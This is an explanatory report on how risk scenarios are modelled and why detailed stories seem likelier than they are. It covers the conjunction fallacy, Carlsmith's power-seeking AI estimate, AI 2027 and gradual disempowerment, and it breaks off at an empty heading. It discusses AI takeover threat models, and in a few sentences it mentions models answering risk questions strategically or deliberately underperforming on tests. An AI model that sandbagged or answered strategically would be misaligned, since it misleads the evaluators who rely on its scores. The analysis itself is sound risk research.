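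None of this tests the probability of a catastrophe. A model can be right about every measured step and still fail because of a step that nobody could measure. Jackson and colleagues reply that risk models are meant to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, and don't have to predict the future perfectly. That is true, but decision-makers still need some way to tell a useful model from a useless one, and the workshop participants did not agree on a standard.

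#### False precision

Putting numbers on the steps adds to the workshop's concern that a very detailed chain looks more accurate than its evidence allows. Small changes in weak estimates can add up to a large change in the result, and a figure such as 4.3 late treatments a year looks like a measurement even if its author invented half of the inputs.

The main remedy is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one estimate at a time and sees how much the result changes. In the simulation of the ignored alert, the 90% range was about 1.5 to 12 late treatments a year. If the hospital learned that nurses close exactly 12% of correct alerts, the range would shrink to about 2.5 to 7. Learning exactly how often later checks fail would narrow it only to about 1.7 to 11. The hospital can therefore tell, before collecting any data, that it should study the closed alerts first.

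The analysis can't reveal a step that the hospital has left out.

#### From a test score to the world

A test score doesn't measure risk by itself. In the cyber study, the team also found no suitable benchmark for tricking people, so it used the hacking tests for those steps too, assuming that an AI system good at hacking would be good at tricking people.

Experts use their judgement to relate test results to real crimes. Jackson and colleagues see this partly as a way to make up for poor tests, and warn that relying on it too much moves the uncertainty into the experts' opinions. Some testers already come closer to the scenario-specific tests that the workshop wanted. They put AI systems in simulated company networks, where the systems have to complete a whole attack rather than just solve a puzzle.

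#### Language models as experts

SaferAI's nine scenarios require thousands of estimates. A language model can produce these in hours, while human experts may get tired or decline to take part.

Human experts and the language model both assessed the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the experts'. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these gaps, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. Only the model assessed the other eight scenarios, so the figures for those scenarios may also be too low.

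The language model sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, which is inconsistent if that system can do everything the weaker one can. The five experts it simulated also agreed with one another more than the real experts did. This may be because all five were the same model, in which case their agreement is not evidence that they were right.

Murray and colleagues tested the model's consistency by asking it about the same AI systems with two different benchmarks, and its answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Consistent answers can still all be too high or too low, and testing their accuracy would require the true values, which nobody has. In an earlier test, the model agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, so the human answers did not provide a clear standard either.

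Asking an AI system how dangerous AI systems are is also somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might recognise such questions and answer them strategically. They don't want to rule out language models, because human experts are scarce, but they recommend combining the models with people and checking them much more thoroughly. A sensible use for now might be to have a model make rough estimates for every step, then spend the experts' limited time on the few steps that affect the result most.

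#### Several models side by side

Many at the workshop thought the field should build several risk models, as climate scientists do, instead of looking for the best one. Models with different assumptions might give similar results, which would be some reason for confidence. If they didn't, the difference would show which assumptions matter.

Models that give different estimates of a risk can still lead to the same decision. Suppose the hospital builds two models of the ignored alert and uses each to test two remedies.

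| | Model A: late treatments a year | Model B: late treatments a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 40 |
| Ending the eight-hour silence when a score rises | 3.5 | 33 |
| A second nurse reviews closed alerts | 2 | 18 |

The totals differ by a factor of ten, but in both models the second nurse prevents more late treatments than the other remedy. If the two remedies cost about the same, the hospital can choose the second nurse without knowing which model is more accurate. The agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same doctor's guess about how carefully the second nurse would work.

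The order is more robust than the figures behind it, but like any ranking, it doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. If the hospital's limit were ten late treatments a year, model A's estimate would be well below the limit and model B's far above it. Jackson and colleagues suggest using cautious, high estimates when enforcing a limit, which here would mean acting on model B until somebody has counted the late treatments.

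## Why do detailed stories seem more likely than they are?

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The whole scenario then has a probability of only about 17%:

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

A sixth step at 70% would lower this to 12%. Each step would need a probability of about 87% for the five-step scenario to have a 50% chance.

Adding details that aren't steps can't make a story more probable either. "A nurse ignores an alert because she is tired" can't be more probable than "a nurse ignores an alert", since every case of the first is also a case of the second. This is the conjunction rule, and the **conjunction fallacy** is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

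The rule applies to the story, not the harm at its end. A patient can get antibiotics late in many ways, and the probability of late treatment includes all of them. An analyst who adds detail to one chain makes that chain less likely to happen as described, even if the detail helps readers understand much better how the harm could occur.

### Linda the bank teller

The best-known test of the rule is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). It describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85%) chose the second option, which can't be more probable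 than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

The students seem to have judged how well each statement fitted Linda. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the two statements correctly. Training in statistics made little difference when the two statements appeared in a list of eight, where 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the error, compared with 89% of undergraduates who had not studied statistics.

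Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the error go away:

| Version of the question | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate both, with the first reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 56% |
| Rate both, asked of graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

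Doctors did no better on medical questions. In one, a woman has a blood clot in her lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. When a list included both "partial paralysis" and "shortness of breath and partial paralysis", most doctors ranked the combination as more likely. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of doctors made this error. When the researchers asked 62 doctors whether they had taken "partial paralysis" to mean that the patient had no other symptom, 60 said they had not.

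Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people go wrong in ordinary work.

### When the added detail is a cause

The details in a risk scenario mostly explain why the next thing happens, whereas Linda's feminism doesn't cause her to work in a bank. Tversky and Kahneman also tested details that explain the next event. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations.

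The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion plus the break. The longer story seemed more than three times as likely, even though it was only one way to reach the same outcome. Similarly, students estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people in North America, but a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

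Tversky and Kahneman think a cause misleads people because they find it easier to judge how likely the effect would be *if* the cause occurred than how likely both are to occur. A break in relations looks quite likely once Soviet tanks are in Warsaw, and that impression raises people's estimate for the whole story. Readers can make the same mistake with the hospital's falsified-record chain. Once they have pictured an intruder changing a patient's recorded temperature, late treatment seems almost inevitable, and they can easily forget how rarely anyone would make that change.

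Another experiment supports this explanation. 58% of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack alone. When the question was instead about one man having had a heart attack and a different man being over 55, only 29% made the same error.

The Istanbul result can be read more charitably, because no forecaster saw both questions and so none contradicted themselves. Some who saw the shorter question may not have thought of Poland. If so, the other group learned something from the longer question, and the group that answered 0.14% was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman partly allow for this by reserving the word "fallacy" for people who compare the two statements directly. But a government that collects estimates one scenario at a time will, like the Istanbul researchers, get numbers that depend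 on how much detail each scenario contains.

### Listing the ways it could happen

A related effect appears when someone lists several routes to an outcome. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis $H$ against its alternative $A$ is

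$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

Suppose a doctor estimates how likely a patient with sepsis is to get antibiotics late. If "late" has a support of 2 in her mind and "on time" has 8, she answers 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. Now somebody rewrites the question as "late because the tool misses the case, because a nurse ignores the alert, or for another reason". Each part brings its own evidence to mind. If the three supports are 1.5, 1 and 1, they total 3.5 and her answer rises to about 30%, though the question still covers the same patients.

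Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. Unpacking the opposite outcome lowers the estimate. If the doctor lists the ways treatment could be on time, and support for that outcome rises from 8 to 12, her answer drops to 23%.

Unpacking differs from the conjunction fallacy because listing alternative routes to an outcome doesn't change its true probability, while adding a condition to a story lowers the story's true probability. A typical risk report does both, because it splits one harm into several chains and then adds detail to each.

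The theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to one. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found cases where the total was higher and others where it was lower. So although unpacking usually inflates an estimate, an analyst can't correct for it with a fixed discount.

Imagining an outcome seems to be enough by itself to make people think it more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season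 were more likely to predict a major bowl invitation, but they did not predict a better season record, so the effect did not appear in every prediction.

Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but explaining it did not add to the effect of imagining it. This effect is a problem for risk analysis because the people who write a scenario spend the longest imagining it, and they often estimate its probability too.

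### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Consultants often recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence, on the theory that experts who imagine several futures will hold their favourite one less firmly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in a study where he collected experts' political and economic predictions over almost 20 years. He had some of the experts work through scenarios for Canada's future, where Quebec might secede, and for the Japanese economy.

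According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts' probabilities for outcomes in Canada added up to 100% when the question was simple. Tetlock then split the outcomes into branches, such as a separatist election victory followed by a referendum during a recession, and asked for a probability for each. The total rose to an average of 158%.

The increase was greatest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many small ideas and change their minds readily. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs in the rest of the study, but in this exercise their probabilities added up to 209%. According to Econlib (2006), foxes who specialised in the topic were the worst affected, presumably because they could think of ways to make each branch believable.

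Tetlock's experts scaled their answers down to add up to 100%, but the foxes' accuracy still fell to the hedgehogs' level. For example, with invented figures, an expert might start with a 10% chance that Canada breaks up and a 90% chance that it doesn't. She then considers six ways it could break up and gives each 10%, which makes 60%, but leaves the chance that it stays together at 90%. Dividing each figure by the overall total of 150% makes them add up to 100%, but the chance of a breakup is now 40%, up from 10%.

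These results are a reason not to use scenario workshops to produce probabilities, at least without some protection against inflated totals. Scenario planning may still be useful for other purposes, since planners in the Shell tradition avoid probabilities altogether.

### How much of it is wording?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of these errors disappear when people think in counts instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had already reported in 1983 that counts reduce the error, so the two sides agreed on that point from the start. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins finds merit in Gigerenzer's programme but much less in his attempt to discredit the earlier findings.

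Gigerenzer's colleague Ralph Hertwig objected that the word "and" is ambiguous. In "we invited friends and colleagues", it includes people who are only one or the other. A student who reads "bank tellers and active feminists" this way is right to give a larger number than for bank tellers alone. Hertwig asked students in Munich how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted various descriptions. The averages were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". With the clearer phrase, the average was no longer higher than for bank tellers alone, though each group had only 30 students.

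Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked each group of students about only one of the descriptions. Some also had to estimate unrelated "filler" categories, such as schoolteachers. These are the average answers to how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description:

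| Description | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers *and* feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers *and are* feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Hertwig had expected "and are" to remove the effect because it can hardly mean "or". It did so only in the middle column, which neither man had predicted. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause, and Kahneman conceded that people can, under some conditions, set aside their sense of what fits. They still disagreed about the reason for the result. Kahneman thought that a person who sees a single description reads it more carefully. Hertwig pointed out that the fillers had lowered the estimate for plain bank tellers, which makes a gap easier to find.

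A similar sketch of a man called James, with artists and Republicans in place of feminists and bank tellers, produced no effect with one filler. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, and the effect appeared again for Linda but not for James. They found no support for the idea that people misread "and". FORRT's replication database entry, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, records the outcome as mixed.

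The error is real, but it depends on the story and on how the question is asked. Risk analysts have little reason to think they avoid it, because they usually judge scenarios in a list, and having other items to compare brought the effect back in the joint study.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the most widely discussed AI scenario of recent years, is a story of this kind. Kokotajlo, Alexander and several co-authors published it in April 2025. It describes how AI progress could accelerate, by the end of 2027, from early agents to a misaligned superintelligence, which is an AI system far more capable than people, with goals its developers did not intend. The story has two endings, one in which the developers race on and one in which they slow down.

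*AI 2027* is presented as both a scenario and a best guess at what the future might look like. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, accepts that it is a scenario but doubts that it is a best guess. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he grants only a very small chance that events will go exactly as written. He complains that *AI 2027* gives no likelihoods for other scenarios, and he compares the way readers react to it with the Linda problem.

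His point about the exact story is correct, but it applies to any scenario with that much detail, including a cheerful one. It doesn't tell us how likely the ending is, because an AI system could escape human control by a route the story doesn't describe. Readers who dismiss the danger because one path to it is improbable, and readers who believe in it because that path is vivid, both make the mistake of judging the outcome by a single story.

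*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more specific criticism, although MIRI is itself very worried about superintelligence. It describes the method as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. This tends to produce a schedule that is too fast, for the same reason that building projects run late. Suppose a story has five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. A writer who picks the likelier duration every time gets a total of 15 months. If the stages are independent, the sequence finishes that quickly only about 8% of the time, and it takes at least 27 months about two-thirds of the time.

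MIRI adds that, as far as it knows, nobody on the project expected events to move as fast as they do in the story. This defends the team's judgement but makes the title an unfortunate choice, because many people will remember the year and never learn that it was not the team's middle estimate.

#### What a grade for pace can show

In 2026 the authors compared the pace of their scenario with events so far. This comparison tests the early steps. If a reader gave each of five steps a probability of 0.7 and the first two have now occurred, the probability of the full story rises from 17% to 34%. The other three steps remain at 0.7 each, unless the reader now trusts the authors more.

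The ending of *AI 2027* depends on later steps of a different kind, in which AI systems acquire goals their developers did not intend and people fail to notice or to act. Rapid progress on programming tests is little evidence that either will happen. Slow progress is weak evidence against them, since the story can run two years late and still end the same way.

#### The case for writing it anyway

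Inference Magazine, in its review *AI 2027*, suggests reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction from the culture of the AI laboratories. It also calls Kokotajlo's 2021 prediction of what AI would be able to do by 2026 shockingly accurate. That is a good reason to take him seriously, but it is only one forecast, and people are more likely to remember a forecaster whose story came true than the many whose stories didn't.

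The stronger defence of a detailed story is that, like any written causal chain, it exposes its assumptions so critics can dispute them. For example, MIRI could object to the schedule because the scenario included one.

Tversky and Kahneman also thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and set bounds on its probability. A scenario can set a lower bound because a harm is at least as likely as any one route to it. If the hospital can show that ignored alerts alone delay treatment for 3% of sepsis patients, the total is at least 3%, however implausible the other chains seem. But Tversky and Kahneman warned against using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

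### What helps

#### The broad outcome before the story

People may still rate a scenario as more likely than the harm it describes, even if they first estimate how likely that harm is by any route. In another version of the heart attack question, students first estimated what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and then what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Yet 65% gave a higher number for the second question.

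Two small changes worked much better. When Tversky and Kahneman also asked for the percentage of men over 55 before the combined question, the error rate fell to 31%. When they asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage, it fell to 25%. With both changes, only 11% of 360 students made the error.

The hospital could therefore ask each expert to imagine 1,000 patients with sepsis and estimate how many get antibiotics late for any reason, how many the tool correctly flags, and how many are treated late because a nurse ignores a correct alert. The same expert has to make all three estimates, because in the joint study, asking for counts did not prevent the error when people saw only one description. These experiments measured the consistency of answers, not their accuracy.

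#### Base rates first

A base rate is how often something happens in similar cases. In Tetlock's study, the experts predicted worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forward. Collins concludes that people who know the base rates should usually predict the most common outcome.

Base rates can also reveal when a scenario's likelihood is overestimated. If the estimates for the hospital's three chains add up to 60 late treatments a year, but its records show 25 from all causes, at least one estimate is too high. An AI catastrophe has no such record, and people will disagree about which past events are similar enough to count. Analysts can still look up base rates for individual steps, where they exist, before writing the story.

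#### Rival scenarios

Support theory suggests that an equally detailed account of how things go well should lower the estimate for the disaster. Carroll's students each imagined only one winner, so his result is consistent with the idea that a single story biases judgement. Tetlock's experts, however, considered many futures and judged all of them too likely. When scenarios are added, the estimates therefore need to add up to a fixed total. The hospital could write one account in which the night shift catches the missed case, then ask its experts to divide 100 patients among the accounts and an "anything else" row. If the share for late treatment is much higher than the experts' first answer, they should be able to name the fact that changed their minds.

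There is some evidence that people can learn this kind of discipline. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a large forecasting project in which volunteers received less than an hour of training a year. Some learned probabilistic reasoning, and others learned to develop scenarios, which included making sure that the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Evidence that training helps people overcome their biases is limited, and Collins calls the benefit found in this project a rare exception. The scenario course also covered assumptions, drivers, and best and worst cases, so the benefit may not have come from the 100% rule. The volunteers were predicting events that could be checked soon afterwards, such as who would win an election, and forecasters of AI disasters rarely get that kind of correction.

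An analyst can test any panel for this effect by asking half of its members to estimate the likelihood of the outcome alone and the other half to estimate the likelihood of the outcome with its story. The same test works for a language model that stands in for experts, as long as the analyst asks the two questions in separate conversations. If the version with the story gets the higher estimate, the analyst should check whether the story contained information that the first group lacked. If it didn't, the analyst should use neither estimate until the panel has compared the two questions side by side.

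## How can scenario analysis understate risk?

Scenario analysis can understate the total risk when the analyst multiplies the probabilities of steps that share a cause as if they were independent, leaves out routes to the harm, or looks for a starting event when the harm builds up slowly. It can also make a single detailed scenario seem likelier than it is, because of the conjunction fallacy.

### Six premises and five per cent

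*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith, who then worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
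| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
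| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

When Carlsmith tried low and then high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. These estimates predate ChatGPT, so they are no guide to what anyone should believe now, but the dispute about how he reached them still matters to anyone who multiplies the probabilities of steps.

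### The multi-stage objection

Nate Soares of MIRI thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) gave his own quick estimates for a three-premise version of the argument, which together came to 77%. Much of the gap arose because he expected powerful AI systems sooner and thought they would be harder to make safe, but he also blamed the method.

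Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain tends to pick a probability near 50% for each step. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. The final probability then depends mostly on how many steps the author wrote down. Four of Carlsmith's six probabilities are within 15 points of 50%, so it was reasonable to worry about this in his estimate.

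Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had earlier named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the calculation has a weakness, which we can show with invented numbers.

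Suppose there was an even chance that Trump was a far better campaigner than the experts thought. If he was, he had an 80% chance of surviving each stage, and if he wasn't, 20%. Any one stage, considered alone, then has a probability of 50%, just as Silver assumed. But the probability of surviving all six is

$$0.5 \times 0.8^6 + 0.5 \times 0.2^6 \approx 0.13$$

This is about eight times the figure for independent stages. The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster applies it properly. Every stage that Trump survives is evidence that he is a good campaigner, so his chance at the next one should go up:

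| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, given the earlier stages | 50% | 68% | 76% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

These six numbers also multiply to 13%. The mistake is to write 50% six times.

### What Carlsmith replied

Carlsmith warned readers about this before Soares did. Citing Yudkowsky, he noted that people struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and that they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admitted that this is only weak evidence that the number of steps wasn't determining his answer, because he was used to the six-premise version and tried to keep his figures consistent.

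In his replies to Soares, he argued that some claims do require many separate things to happen. The chance that you win the lottery and soon after get hit by lightning while a shark is eating you is tiny, and grouping the events doesn't make it larger. An argument should have as many steps as it needs. If one factor affects several steps, the author should make that factor a premise. For Trump, this means estimating how likely he is to be a very effective campaigner, then estimating his chances both if he is and if he isn't.

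Soares also asked which outcome should have to meet a long list of conditions. He imagined someone claiming that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is pretty easy, and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. If those conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival is only 22.5% likely. Carlsmith rightly objected that humanity might survive without all three, but by the same reasoning a catastrophe might not need all six of his premises. A 5% chance of catastrophe and a 22.5% chance of survival can't both be correct, so an analyst who writes out both lists will at least notice that one of them is missing something.

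An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. Carlsmith expected a sufficiently frightening AI disaster to lead to research bans and international agreements, which would make a complete loss of control less likely. Soares doubted this because he did not expect Covid-19 to end risky research on viruses, even though it had done some ten trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith pointed to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, much smaller disasters that people did react to. He nevertheless said he was considering a closer link between the trillion-dollar disaster and the final loss of power. Raising the probability of that last step from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%.

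Judging the probability of each step given the earlier ones is sound, as Carlsmith set out to do. Soares gave good reasons to think that people who try this will usually arrive at too low a probability. But he didn't show that 77% was right, because that figure depends on beliefs about AI that can't be tested with a rule for multiplying probabilities.

### Shared causes in current risk models

Most current AI risk models treat their estimates as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from defenders, so an attack that gets past one step is more likely to get past the next. Modelling every such link is hard, because five estimates form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Adding one shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, to a Bayesian network is usually easier.

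A shared error can also make a study underestimate the risk in every scenario. Murray and colleagues give the example of tests that miss some of what an AI system can do, either because the testers don't try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperforms. Every model that uses those test scores will then understate the risk.

### Ten improbable routes

Suppose a hospital can think of ten ways to lose its patient records in the next ten years, from a ransomware attack to a burst pipe above the servers. Each has a 7% chance, so nobody loses sleep over any of them. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

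$$1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 0.52$$

An analyst who wrote out only three of the ten would get 20%, even with a perfect estimate for each.

Here a shared cause has the opposite effect. If all ten depended on the same neglected backup and happened together or not at all, the chance of losing the records would be only 7%. Positive dependence makes a chain more likely, since every step has to happen, but makes it less likely that at least one of several routes leads to harm. Assuming independence throughout can therefore lead an analyst to underestimate the probability of each chain and then overstate how much combining the chains raises the total.

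Carlsmith called his 5% a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added only a percentage point or two for such cases. He explained in his exchange with Soares that almost any story of this kind of catastrophe would include most of his premises.

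Some models include a **leak**, a term for routes that nobody has listed. It serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios. Suppose criminals have a 20% chance of getting into a company by email and a 10% chance through a software flaw. Without a leak, their overall chance of getting in is 28%. A leak of 5% raises it to about 32%, and a leak of 20% raises it to about 42%.

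Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they may have missed some paths. They also say their choice of scenarios leans towards familiar kinds of attack. It could miss, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. They consider this acceptable for estimates covering the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk. That seems reasonable, but the argument is weaker for estimates that cover more years.

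Experts at the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that a model covering only a fraction of the possible scenarios will underestimate the total risk, so many current methods may give only a lower bound. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has good lists of attacks, and nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

A lower bound can still show that a system's risk exceeds a regulator's limit. If the total for three chains is already over the limit, finding a fourth won't bring it back under. But a total below the limit doesn't show that the system is safe. And the total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the three chains aren't too high.

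### The pruned fault tree

People are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In their 1978 paper *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate what share of failures belonged to each branch of a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine, vandalism and "all other problems".

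Other groups saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Those causes then belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have grown a great deal.

| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 8% | |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14% | 47% |
| Without battery, fuel system and engine | 23% | 61% |

The right-hand column adds up what the first group gave to the missing branches and to "other". The second tree left out the battery, the most common cause on the full tree, and most people given that tree seem hardly to have noticed. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the missing causes. Some people may have counted a missing fault under a remaining branch, such as a bad spark plug under "engine", but that could hardly explain gaps this large.

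An expert who looks at a hospital's three chains and assigns a 5% probability to "anything else" may be making the same mistake. A better method is to have two teams list routes to late treatment independently. Suppose one team finds 12 routes, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes, so it probably found about half of all the routes, which suggests a total of about 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about four are still missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, because they will tend to miss the same routes, so one team should include people from outside the hospital.

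### Preparing for influenza

British officials had ranked a pandemic among the country's most serious risks for years before Covid-19, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong one. The UK's pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. The 2017 public risk register had a separate entry for other new infectious diseases, in which officials expected several thousand people to fall ill and up to 100 to die, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

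Officials had no scenario in between, for a new disease that wasn't influenza but spread just as widely. This gap affected the plans as well as the numbers. In the influenza strategy, planners assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so they gave little thought to mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine on a national scale.

Officials had given a pandemic one of their highest ratings, so they had not dismissed it as too unlikely. The rating may even have made things worse by giving the impression that somebody had dealt with the subject. The Inquiry recommended replacing the single reasonable worst case with a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

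Planners could do this without adding dozens of pandemics to the register, by keeping the influenza scenario and changing one property at a time. For example, they could ask what happens if people can infect others before they feel ill. An AI developer could do the same with its phishing scenario by replacing the criminal group with an unsupervised AI agent. The developer can leave the variant out if the existing safeguards still work, but otherwise the variant needs its own causal chain.

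### Harm without a starting event

A longer list doesn't help with a harm that no particular event sets off. Suppose a hospital's nurses recognise 80% of sepsis cases without the tool. Each year they rely on it more and lose 8% of their remaining skill, so after ten years they recognise about 35%. The largest drop in any one year is 6.4 percentage points, so a hospital that investigates only annual drops of ten points or more would miss the decline.

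Then the server fails one night, and a patient dies. The hospital will correctly call the server failure that night's initiating event, but the same failure would have been much less dangerous ten years earlier.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar argument about catastrophes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts *decisive* risks, such as a sudden takeover by an AI system, with *accumulative* ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, security failures, mass surveillance and economic disruption reinforce one another and weaken a society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

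In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors argue that even a final shock is unnecessary. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI does more of the work, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to resist losing it in another. For example, a company that no longer needs its staff has more money to lobby for rules that make replacing people easier. All this can happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone making a decision that looks disastrous at the time.

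Carlsmith's calculation excludes such an outcome because he deliberately considered only AI systems that seek power. Murray and colleagues don't claim to cover such diffuse harms either, and consider their method suited to risks with an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. If 10,000 companies each replace two people in the same year, each can truthfully report that it made a small change, but no scenario includes the 20,000 people looking for work at the same time.

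The case for accumulating risk can overstate the danger, because almost any trend ends in disaster if someone extends it far enough, and a slow harm leaves time to notice and correct it. The hospital could train its nurses, for example. The main question is whether the ability to correct the problem shrinks as the harm grows. In the hospital it might, if the nurses who remember working without the tool retire. Kulveit and his co-authors think it would for society, because people would be losing the influence they need to change course. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics and economics, and so far there is little evidence either way.

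### What could replace a chain

An analyst can follow a quantity instead of an event. The analyst writes down its current level, what lowers it and what raises it. In the hospital, let $S_t$ be the percentage of sepsis cases that nurses recognise unaided in year $t$, and suppose training adds $r$ percentage points a year:

$$S_{t+1} = 0.92\,S_t + r$$

The level falls towards zero without training and settles at 4/0.08 = 50% if training adds four points a year. To keep the nurses at 80%, training must add 6.4 points a year. These numbers are invented, but the hospital could measure the real ones by having nurses judge old cases without seeing the score. It should decide in advance what level is too low, because people get used to each year's result.

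The hospital can then put the changing level back into an ordinary chain. If the server is down three nights a year and two patients develop sepsis on each of those nights, nurses who recognise 80% of cases miss 1.2 patients a year, while nurses who recognise 35% miss 3.9. The hospital still needs the server chain, but has to recalculate it as its staff change.

A single level isn't enough when many people react to one another, as companies and workers do. Jackson and colleagues mention agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many actors and how they affect each other. A modeller could give each of 10,000 simulated companies a rule for when to replace staff, then let each company's decisions change the wages and sales of the other companies. This could reveal the crowd of job seekers that no company's own scenario includes. However, the modeller has to invent many of the rules,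 and the wrong rules can make a simulation as misleading as a chain with missing steps.

### Which error is larger?

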